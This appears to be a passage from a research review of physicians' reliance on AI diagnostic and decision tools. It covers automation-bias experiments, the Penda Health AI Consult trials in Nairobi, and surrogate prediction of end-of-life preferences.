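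| Conditions | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| No feedback on the correct answer | −0.17 |
| Feedback | 0.12 |
| AI explanations without feedback | −0.31 |
| AI explanations with feedback | 0.30 |

Only the negative result for explanations without feedback was clearly different from zero. No study randomly varied whether people received feedback, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways. The pattern is still plausible, because an explanation may sound equally convincing whether the AI is right or wrong, and people can learn to tell the difference only if they later find out whether the AI was right.

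That is less encouraging for subjective decisions because they have no correct answer to show afterwards. A physician could still find out what later happened to the patient, but Berger and colleagues warn that noisy or delayed feedback hinders learning.

Evidence specific to language models is still limited. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten peer-reviewed studies that compared clinicians with and without such models. Only two could be pooled for overall scores in diagnosis and management. Together they showed a gain of 4.88 percentage points, but the prediction interval, which estimates the range of effects to expect in a new setting, ran from −32 to +41, too wide for a hospital to plan around.

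### A newer model on the same cases

All three trials used GPT-4, which later models have long since surpassed. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (*Science*, 2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues gave the same management cases to OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from September 2024 that is itself now far behind the best models. Its median score was 89%, compared with 42% for GPT-4 alone, 41% for physicians with GPT-4 and 34% for physicians with their usual resources in the earlier trial. On the six diagnostic cases, o1-preview scored 97%, not significantly more than GPT-4's 92%.

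In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd criticizes the 89% score, arguing that the marking scheme rewards long lists. One question about unexplained weight loss offers 19 points across 22 items, and there is no penalty for unnecessary tests. A scan of the abdomen earns one point, the same as asking whether the patient can afford food. The physicians had also answered the cases in an earlier trial, with different graders.

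The criticism fits Goh and colleagues' finding that longer answers scored higher, so the gap between 89% and 34% probably exaggerates the difference in judgment. Long lists probably don't explain the whole gap, however, because GPT-4 can also write them and scored only 42%.

Brodeur and colleagues also used real records from 76 emergency patients in Boston. At the first assessment, when little information was available, the related model o1 gave the exact or a very close diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for two experienced physicians assessing the same patients. At hospital admission, the figures were 82%, 79% and 70%. The physicians who graded the answers did not know which came from the AI and could rarely guess. This part of the study did not involve the disputed marking scheme, but it tested only diagnosis. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating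 performance of a large language model*, the computer scientist Gustavo Carneiro stressed that the task was to offer a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time or manage patients.

No physician worked with o1 or o1-preview in these experiments. Physicians using GPT-4 scored about as well as the AI alone on management, but well below it on diagnosis when they used the ordinary chatbot, so it is hard to predict how much patients would benefit from a newer model's ability. A model that covers 89% of the panel's list would probably mention most of the ways to handle the lung nodule. The physician would still have to find out whether this patient is likely to come back for a scan and how they feel about a biopsy. Neither the 89% nor the 34% measures how well anyone does that.

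## Physicians given wrong AI advice

Physicians who used GPT-4 could gain from it because most of its suggestions were sound. Researchers studying how physicians handle unsound advice usually have to plant it, since nobody knows in advance where a real system will fail. They mostly look for automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it enough, even when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that aviation researchers described this bias first. Medical researchers took up the idea later.

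### Sixty patients with an invented disease

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 223 physicians in two experiments to treat "Lyndsay syndrome", a fictitious disease, with an experimental drug. Each physician saw 60 patients. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as "lowly sensitive". The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

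The AI's labels did not predict which patients the drug would help. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues took the correct rating to be the difference between the two recovery rates.

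| Experiment and AI label | Patients given the drug | Average effectiveness rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Drug works, "lowly sensitive" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug useless, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Drug useless, "lowly sensitive" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

Physicians in both experiments concluded that the drug worked better for the patients the AI had favoured, and those in the second also concluded that a useless drug worked. The first mistake would have done more harm to real patients, because on average 13 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" patients in the first experiment went without a drug that worked. About seven more of them would have recovered with it.

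In the first experiment, the physicians also rated the AI's reliability and answered a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI in general. Neither measure predicted how often they gave the drug. Trust was a poor predictor of reliance, as it was among the prescribers of antidepressants.

### Why the outcomes taught them so little

Each physician received 60 results, which is more feedback than most doctors ever get on a new drug. But following the AI made its labels look correct. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients and about 48% of the others would have recovered, only because more of the first group got the drug. A physician who kept a rough mental tally of recoveries would have thought the AI was right. Comparing treated patients with different labels exposes the error, because they recovered equally often.

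To discover that the drug was useless, physicians also had to compare treated patients with untreated ones. In the second experiment, they left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated, on average, so they saw little of what happened without the drug. In both experiments, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for this group at close to 70, and 70% of treated patients recovered. Many may have been reporting how often treated patients got better, without subtracting those who would have recovered anyway.

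Chance made the AI's error even harder to detect. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. Recovery rates in groups that small differ by 18 percentage points or more about a fifth of the time, even when the drug works equally well in both. The physicians' own results therefore could not rule out the 18-point gap they came to believe in. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable. Physicians learn to follow tested classification systems unless they have a strong reason not to, and these physicians knew nothing else about the disease.

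This defence is weaker for the second experiment. A physician who compared the treated and untreated patients among all 60 would usually have estimated the drug's effect to be within about 24 points of zero, far below the ratings the physicians actually gave.

The participants came from an online survey platform and reported their own profession. Because the disease was invented, they also lacked the knowledge they would normally use to question an AI. But real treatment is often harder to learn from, because results may take months, patients differ in many ways, and a doctor can't withhold a promising drug from a few people just to check a label.

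### Planted errors in diagnosis

Errors in a diagnosis might be easier to catch, because physicians can compare the advice with the findings in front of them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) tested this with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

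*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one case. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing, weakness that worsened through the day, and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the connection between nerves and muscles. The AI suggested ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement, and cited a muscle test that did not appear in the case.

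Physicians who were given some wrong advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The advice contained errors in only half the cases, so if both groups did equally well on the others, the unadjusted difference on the cases with errors was about 23 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only around 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the errors may have been larger.

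The 84.9% includes any benefit physicians got from good advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't separate how much of the gap came from the harm of bad advice and how much from the lack of good advice. Bihorac points out that the trial also doesn't show whether the course helped, because everyone took it.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) did measure how clinicians performed without AI. In the study, 457 US hospital clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist reports that each clinician saw nine written cases, and that about half received explanations with the AI's predictions. Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points, using figures from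 McKnight's Senior Living.

| AI model | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Systematically biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy about four times as much as standard predictions raised it. On these figures, clinicians would have been more accurate without AI if more than about a fifth of the predictions they saw had been biased in this way.

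The explanations highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used, which sometimes made its fault visible. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that relied on low bone density in patients over 80, which has no bearing on what was wrong with their lungs. Yet explanations recovered only 2.3 points of the loss, which was not statistically significant. Highlighting the bone only helps a clinician notice it, and the clinician must still realise that it is irrelevant and reach the right diagnosis.

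Experience partly protects physicians from wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

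### Deference to machines, or just bad information?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu reply that such losses may come from inaccurate information in general, and not from a special deference to machines. A colleague's confident mistake or a mix-up of blood samples can also mislead a physician. In the ALS case, for example, the AI invented evidence as well as misjudging it. A physician who believed the muscle test had taken place had some reason to consider ALS, and would have had the same reason if a neurologist had mentioned the test.

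The trial in Pakistan cannot settle this question. It was registered as *Trust or Verify?* with the aim of measuring automation bias precisely, but both groups had ChatGPT, and neither received the same errors from a human.

Resolving the dispute over whether physicians defer more to AI than to human specialists requires a control group of physicians who read the same wrong advice, word for word, but believe a human specialist wrote it. If the advice lowered accuracy by 12 points under both labels, there would be no sign of special deference to AI. If it lowered accuracy by 12 points under the AI label and 5 under the specialist's, the 7-point difference would be due to the belief that a machine wrote it. The experiment should also include correct advice under both labels, in case physicians take all AI advice more seriously, and a group that receives no advice.

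In *Do as AI say* (2021), physicians read chest X-rays with advice written by human experts. Some of the advice was wrong, and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the physicians' diagnoses less accurate whichever label it carried. This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, as does the randomized study in which medical faculty adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they thought an AI or a specialist had made them. But *Do as AI say* used only eight cases, and its advice predates today's chatbots. Some researchers worry that fluent, confident text makes automation bias more likely, though *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly.

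*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) controlled for errors that physicians would have made without seeing the AI's advice. In the study, 13 family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant followed every conversation but displayed its suggestions in only some of them. When its leading suggestion was wrong, physicians gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they could not.

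Even if the AI did mislead physicians, about two-thirds of their errors that matched the AI's might have happened anyway, because a case that misleads an AI often misleads a doctor too. The difference between the groups could also be due to chance (*p* = 0.09). Counting every matching error as automation bias would therefore greatly exaggerate the bias.

The assistant also helped physicians, who included the correct diagnosis among their three suggestions in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. The comparison was somewhat tilted in the assistant's favour, since physicians without it could not look anything up, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes it. Still, this is the kind of comparison Rodman and Zwaan favour. *Human AI dyads need new evaluation models* (2026) summarises their argument that researchers should ask whether a physician reasons better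 with an AI than alone, since a biased AI can still be useful.

There is little evidence from ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a real-world trial in which a statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's report from those of doctors who had not. The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. But the notes would also be similar if the doctors had ignored the reports, or if the chatbot had written roughly what the doctors would have written themselves.

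Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu seem to be right that no one has shown physicians defer more to AI than to people in these tasks. Wrong advice harms patients whether it comes from a person or an AI, and a faulty AI model can give the same wrong advice in thousands of hospitals, whereas a neurologist's mistake usually affects one patient. But if these researchers are right, warning physicians about AI will not be enough, because they need ways to tell good advice from bad from either source.

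### Judging before seeing the AI

Simply making physicians more sceptical of AI would lead them to reject good advice as well as bad, which matters most where the AI is better than they are.

*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reviews studies in which asking physicians to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's reduced reliance on wrong recommendations. But it also cites evidence that experts who judged first were less likely to use the AI's advice even when the AI was more accurate than they were.

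*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested human oversight of an AI that became less accurate during the study. The 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers call them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. They were told that the AI was 96% accurate, but it was right for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the next ten, and none of the last ten. Half the participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's.

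Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, and judging before seeing the AI's answer made no difference overall. In the last block, participants who judged first were less accurate than the others (52% compared with 65%). With only two possible answers, an AI that is always wrong disagrees with people only when they are right, so every time someone in that group switched to the AI's answer, a correct classification became incorrect.

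The participants might have switched less if they had trusted themselves more. Their unaided answers stayed about as accurate throughout, but their confidence in those answers fell before their trust in the AI did. They had read that the AI was 96% accurate, and they seem to have taken each disagreement as evidence that they were wrong. Only 6 of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable.

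A real system would rarely fail this fast or this completely. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording. This mismatch may have caused some of the errors, but it should also have been a warning that something was wrong.

Having physicians judge a case before seeing the AI's advice reassured patients in Schaffernak and colleagues' experiments. It would also give a hospital a record of its physicians' initial judgments, which it could use to notice a sudden rise in disagreements with the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy physician to detect this kind of failure.

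### Reliability on cases like this one

The figures that the heart-sound participants read described their AI's overall performance and were badly misleading by the end. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 272 participants that compared five ways of telling people how well an AI performs. Stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve participants' decisions, but telling them how well it had done on earlier cases similar to the current one did, especially when the AI was wrong but confident.

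Suppose an AI is right about 95% of ear images but only 60% of those with a scarred eardrum. A clinician looking at a scarred eardrum needs the 60% figure, and the 95% figure would encourage overtrust. Showing the AI's accuracy on similar earlier cases seems to work differently from an explanation, because the participants who made better decisions did not say they understood the system any better. However, they may not have been physicians, and the method helps only if the system correctly identifies similar earlier cases. It would also have been slow to reveal that the heart-sound AI was failing, because that AI's record was good until it broke.

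Another way to flag doubtful advice is to have other AI models rate it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a score averaged from three other language models' ratings. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

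The trial tested the two signals together. Given Gurney and colleagues' result, the traffic light probably accounted for most of the effect. It should catch an error that only one model makes, such as an invented muscle test, more easily than one that all the models learned from the same sources.

### Who answers for the decision

Physicians might check AI advice more carefully if they knew they would have to answer for it. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, randomly assigned licensed physicians to four groups and analysed 96 of them, 24 per group. Each physician diagnosed ten cases adapted from China's medical licensing exam, saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis, and could then revise their own. Three groups each read a different statement about how physicians and the AI's developers shared responsibility, with a matching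 reminder before the final answer, and the fourth group was the control. In the "dynamic" version, the reminder appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed.

| Responsibility | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Shared equally | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Dynamic, with prompts at disagreement | 71.7% | 0.04 |

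Making physicians fully responsible had no measurable benefit. Sharing responsibility equally made the gap between their confidence and accuracy much wider, perhaps because each physician felt that someone else was also checking. That group was also less accurate, but the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). Prompts at the moment of disagreement improved accuracy and narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy.

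This is the largest gain from any of the remedies, but it is unclear what produced it. Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible anyone felt, so a simple prompt to look again might have worked as well. They also didn't plant errors or separate the cases in which GPT-5.2 was right from those in which it was wrong. Physicians in the dynamic group changed their answers more often than those in the control group, so the prompts may have helped them accept good advice rather than reject bad advice, which would make the prompts a remedy for undertrust. Liu and Wu also warn that physicians might eventually ignore the prompts.

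Every group in this trial, including the control group, judged first. What happens after a disagreement appears seems to matter more, and the heart-sound experiment gave participants no help with that.

### Remedies without reference answers

All these experiments used reference answers or expert marking schemes to test whether a remedy worked, but only one remedy needs reference answers to operate.

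| Remedy | Needs reference answers to operate? |
|---|---|
| Judging first | No |
| Accuracy on similar past cases | Yes, for every past case |
| Ratings from other AI models | No |
| Prompts at disagreement | No |

For the patient with a lung mass, a hospital could show how accurate the AI's cancer estimates have been for masses of the same size and shape. It could not do the same for the advice to wait. It might record how many earlier patients regretted waiting, but regret depends heavily on luck.

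Ratings from other models would still catch invented tests and wrong complication rates, but they would be much weaker evidence about how to weigh the risks. Three models trained on similar text may all recommend an early biopsy, so the physician could see a green light even if the patient would disagree.

Judging before seeing the AI's advice could be useful if the patient did it too. A patient who first said what they feared most would be harder to sway towards the AI's recommendation, and the physician could check that recommendation against the patient's priorities. None of these experiments tested this, and the heart-sound results show that people can abandon their own judgment even after recording it.

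Prompting physicians when they disagree with the AI probably transfers best to subjective decisions, because it doesn't depend on either side being right. For the lung mass, the AI could prompt the physician to consider whether they disagree about the chance of cancer, which the physician can check, or about how to weigh the risks, which is a question for the patient. This wouldn't help when the physician and the AI agree but have both misjudged the patient.

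## Primary care in Nairobi: building clinicians' use of AI in daily practice

Experiments with written cases usually last an hour or two, so they cannot show whether clinicians come to rely on an AI they work with every day. Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi, has used an AI tool with real patients since 2024. The tool, AI Consult, uses an OpenAI language model to check clinicians' decisions during a visit. Penda and OpenAI published their results in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025).

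Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year supervised internship. They treat patients of all ages for almost any complaint.

### From a button to a background check

The first version of AI Consult gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. According to *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns*, its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months of 2024, and clinicians' confidence in it grew. But a clinician who is wrongly sure of a diagnosis has no reason to click, and the researchers recommended finding alternatives to advice that clinicians have to request.

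Clinicians who did ask the AI often made no changes. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from that year. The AI's guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of them, yet clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%. The reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 records (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. Penda's earlier audit of 100 cases found no harmful advice. At a rate of 7.8%, it would have found about eight cases, so the two teams probably applied different standards.

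The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs in the background. Whenever a clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the notes without the patient's name to the model GPT-4o, along with instructions based on Kenyan guidelines. The result appears as one of three signals:

- a green checkmark, which means no concerns
- a yellow bell for a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore
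- a red pop-up for a safety-critical concern, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing

The clinician can then change or keep the decision. In one visit, a clinician diagnosed tonsillitis in a vomiting two-year-old. A red alert flagged that the blood test also showed anaemia, and the clinician added it to the diagnosis.

Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda also relaxed the alerts about incomplete histories, because clinicians may start to ignore a system that interrupts too often.

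### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. The AI still ran for the second group but did not show its alerts, so the researchers could see which ones those clinicians would have received.

Korom and colleagues report a total of 39,849 visits, but their two groups (20,589 and 18,990) add up to 39,579. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives the first group as 20,859, so two swapped digits probably explain the difference.

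A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the AI. The table shows results for the main period, which began on 1 March, and compares them with the first month. The error rates are approximate, calculated from the reductions Korom and colleagues report.

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) | Relative reduction in first month |
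|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 16.7% |
| Investigations | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 13.8% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 6.4% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 4.3% |

This amounts to one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. Even with the AI, the reviewers found an error in about half of treatment plans. Visits also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

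Some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, and the reviewers saw only the notes. A clinician who asked how long a cough had lasted but did not write down the answer could have been marked as having made an error. This probably matters most for history-taking, where the reduction in errors was largest. Longer notes are less likely to explain the fall in inappropriate prescriptions.

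Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit. Among those treated with AI Consult, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients responded.

Patients' behaviour may be a poor guide to the quality of their treatment. Patients who reviewers judged had received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate medication (7.9% versus 12.3%). One reason may be that some people are happier to leave with an antibiotic, even if they do not need it.

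### Getting clinicians to act on red alerts

Penda tracked how often visits were "left in red", meaning that the AI's final check of at least one part of the visit still produced a red alert. At the start, this happened in 35–40% of visits whether or not clinicians could see the alerts, so seeing them had barely changed what clinicians did.

In March, Penda began to support the tool's use more actively. A respected colleague at each clinic coached the others, and managers explained why the tool mattered. In training sessions, clinical leaders discussed real cases in which someone had acted on a red alert. Each clinician also learned their left-in-red rate and how it ranked among their peers, which surprised many of them. Some clinicians had been writing their notes after the patient had collected the medicine, so Penda coached them to write during the visit.

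The left-in-red rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. This is good evidence that clinicians responded to the warnings more often, but weaker evidence that the support was the reason, because Penda had also fixed software problems that made the AI slow and its red alerts unreliable, and clinicians had gained practice. A better test would be to give every clinic the repaired tool and randomly choose which ones receive coaching and feedback.

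Clearing more alerts also doesn't show that clinicians' reliance on the AI is well calibrated. Reviewers found errors in 68% of treatments left in red and 34% of those left in green, so the colours were informative. But nearly a third of the treatments and more than half of the diagnoses left in red were acceptable, so a clinician who obeyed every alert would have changed some sound decisions. Ranking clinicians by their left-in-red rate could encourage them to do this, or to reword a note until the alert disappears.

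Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which at least one first check gave a red alert also fell from 45% to 35%, with no such fall in the other group. Clinicians with the tool may have learned to avoid mistakes, or to write notes the AI was less likely to flag.

### Who judged the treatments, and who paid

Many treatment decisions in primary care have more than one reasonable answer. The reviewers scored each plan from 1 to 5, and only a 1 or 2 counted as an error. A safe, reasonable treatment that was not the standard first choice could receive a 3. The reviewers therefore judged whether a plan was acceptable rather than whether it matched a single correct one. Three physicians had agreed on an example for each score.

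Two reviewers independently rated each of 1,387 visits, and they still often disagreed about whether the treatment contained an error. Their kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.22. Given how common errors were, this means they agreed on roughly 61% of visits, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups, but a shared preference for thorough notes could create one.

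OpenAI made the model, funded the study, selected the reviewers, and took part in the analysis and writing. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda. The sample was random and the reviewers didn't know which clinicians had the AI, which limits how much these interests could have affected the ratings. Ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.1's ratings may have shown a larger reduction because a language model had also guided the writing of the notes.

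### The follow-up trial

A later trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI Consult helped patients. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

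The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or being harmed by a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds were 23% lower with the AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures but could have missed a modest benefit.

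It could also miss rare but important successes. In Michigan Public (2026), a Penda clinical officer credits the tool with helping her find an infant's heart problem, which a specialist then confirmed.

As in the first study, clinicians with the AI wrote better notes. When Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 1.7 times as high with AI Consult. But prescribing for specific conditions hardly changed. For example, 76% of feverish patients in the AI group received antibiotics, compared with 79% in the other group. The trial also did not show that patients recovered more often with the AI.

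The trial added no incentives to follow the AI. The physicians examined 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. Like the intensive care clinicians who used the sepsis model, most followed only some of the advice.

The physicians thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28.4% of cases. They must have objected to at least 521 of the 805 responses that did not fully follow the AI's advice, even if they also objected to every response that did. By their standard, clinicians relied on the AI too little. But the physicians had read the AI's advice and had not met the patients, so they may have been too hard on clinicians who departed from it.

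### When the reviewer has met the patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people who read notes and people who see patients judge AI assistance the same way. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, health workers with less training than physicians drafted a care plan for each patient, read a language model's feedback and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated the draft and revised plans without being told which was which. The health workers' plans were not used for treatment.

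The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading the feedback. The physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions lowered that figure by only 0.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

Academic doctors read the notes for 59 of these patients and rated the plans. By their ratings, the AI's feedback lowered the share of plans with an error by 15.8 percentage points. By the ratings of the physicians who had met the same patients, the drop was only 3.6 points, which could easily be due to chance. These 59 patients are not typical, because the researchers chose them partly for sharp differences between the physicians' ratings of the two plans.

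Much of the disagreement seems to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The AI prompted more care for them, and the academic doctors expected more benefit from that care than the physicians did. The academic doctors had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better. But the physicians had spoken to the patients and may have doubted that they would keep up a more demanding treatment.

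This weakens the evidence from Nairobi, since both Penda studies judged the quality of decisions from written records. It does not overturn that evidence, because Penda's clinicians had different training and used a more developed tool while treating their own patients.

### Did clinicians trust the AI?

The first Penda study recorded how clinicians responded to warnings, how satisfied they were and how reviewers rated their decisions, but it did not measure trust. Of the 57 clinicians with AI Consult, 36 answered an anonymous survey. All 36 said it improved their care. Of these, 42% were "very satisfied" with it and the rest were "somewhat satisfied". A clinician could give those answers and still doubt the AI's advice on a difficult case.

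Korom and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the ignored alerts that clinicians need to trust the AI more. They also point out that clinicians may not have seen or read an alert, and OpenAI says many did not realise how important the red ones were. *Feasibility, acceptance, and workflow integration of an AI-enabled clinical decision support system* (Kamau, Mbugua and colleagues, 2026) evaluated another AI tool in neighbouring Kiambu County and found that the main barrier was friction in daily work, not reluctance to use AI.

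Greater reliance does not prove greater trust, either. A clinician might act on an alert because a colleague's example convinced her that the AI was useful, or because her manager would see her ranking. Korom told TIME that Penda probably would not want its clinicians to be completely without the tool. Once an employer expects people to use an AI, their use is weaker evidence of what they think of it.

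Patients' trust is equally uncertain. The follow-up trial measured patients' satisfaction, which was similar in both groups, but not their trust. The patients did not know which group they were in and never saw the AI's advice. Agweyu and colleagues, who reported the trial, still suggest that a well-integrated tool need not diminish the human side of care on which patients' trust depends.

Few studies of this kind measure trust directly. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues, 2026) found that only one of the six studies it reviewed on AI for remote consultations had done so. The researchers in Nigeria asked health workers about trust, and 17 of 19 said they trusted the model's advice. Yet they followed only about a third of its recommendations, and were barely better than chance at picking the ones that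 brought their plans closer to the physician's.

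## End-of-life care: predicting what a patient would want

Unlike the Nairobi clinicians' patients, patients who are unconscious or have severe dementia often cannot say what they want, so someone else has to judge whether they would want treatment that might prolong their life.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes the case of S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped. Six months later, she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on artificial feeding. She had left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagreed about whether she would have wanted the feeding to continue.

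### Deciding as the patient would have decided

In many countries, someone who decides for a patient who can't, called a surrogate, is supposed to make the decision the patient would have made. This standard is called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates it into a factual question (what would the patient have chosen, if able to?) and an ethical claim that others should act on the answer. But not every country uses this standard. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), a paper on AI agents for planning future care, describes a country where doctors make resuscitation decisions based on the patient's best interests and need not follow a surrogate's instructions.

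Surrogates are often wrong about what a patient would want. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) summarise their 2006 review of 16 studies. A typical study asked people whether they would want resuscitation if, for example, they were in a coma and unlikely to wake, and asked their surrogates to predict the answer. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin.

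Discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy either. *I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 study of older couples, cites earlier research suggesting that such conversations only make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. Surrogates may err partly because they use their own preferences as a guide. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019), 153 people in relationships made hypothetical end-of-life decisions and predicted that their partners would choose much as they themselves would.

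Better predictions would not help patients whose surrogates already know their wishes and override them. In a US survey experiment by Nicholas, Langa and colleagues (2024), people were more likely to ignore a patient's preferences about life-extending treatment when the patient had dementia.

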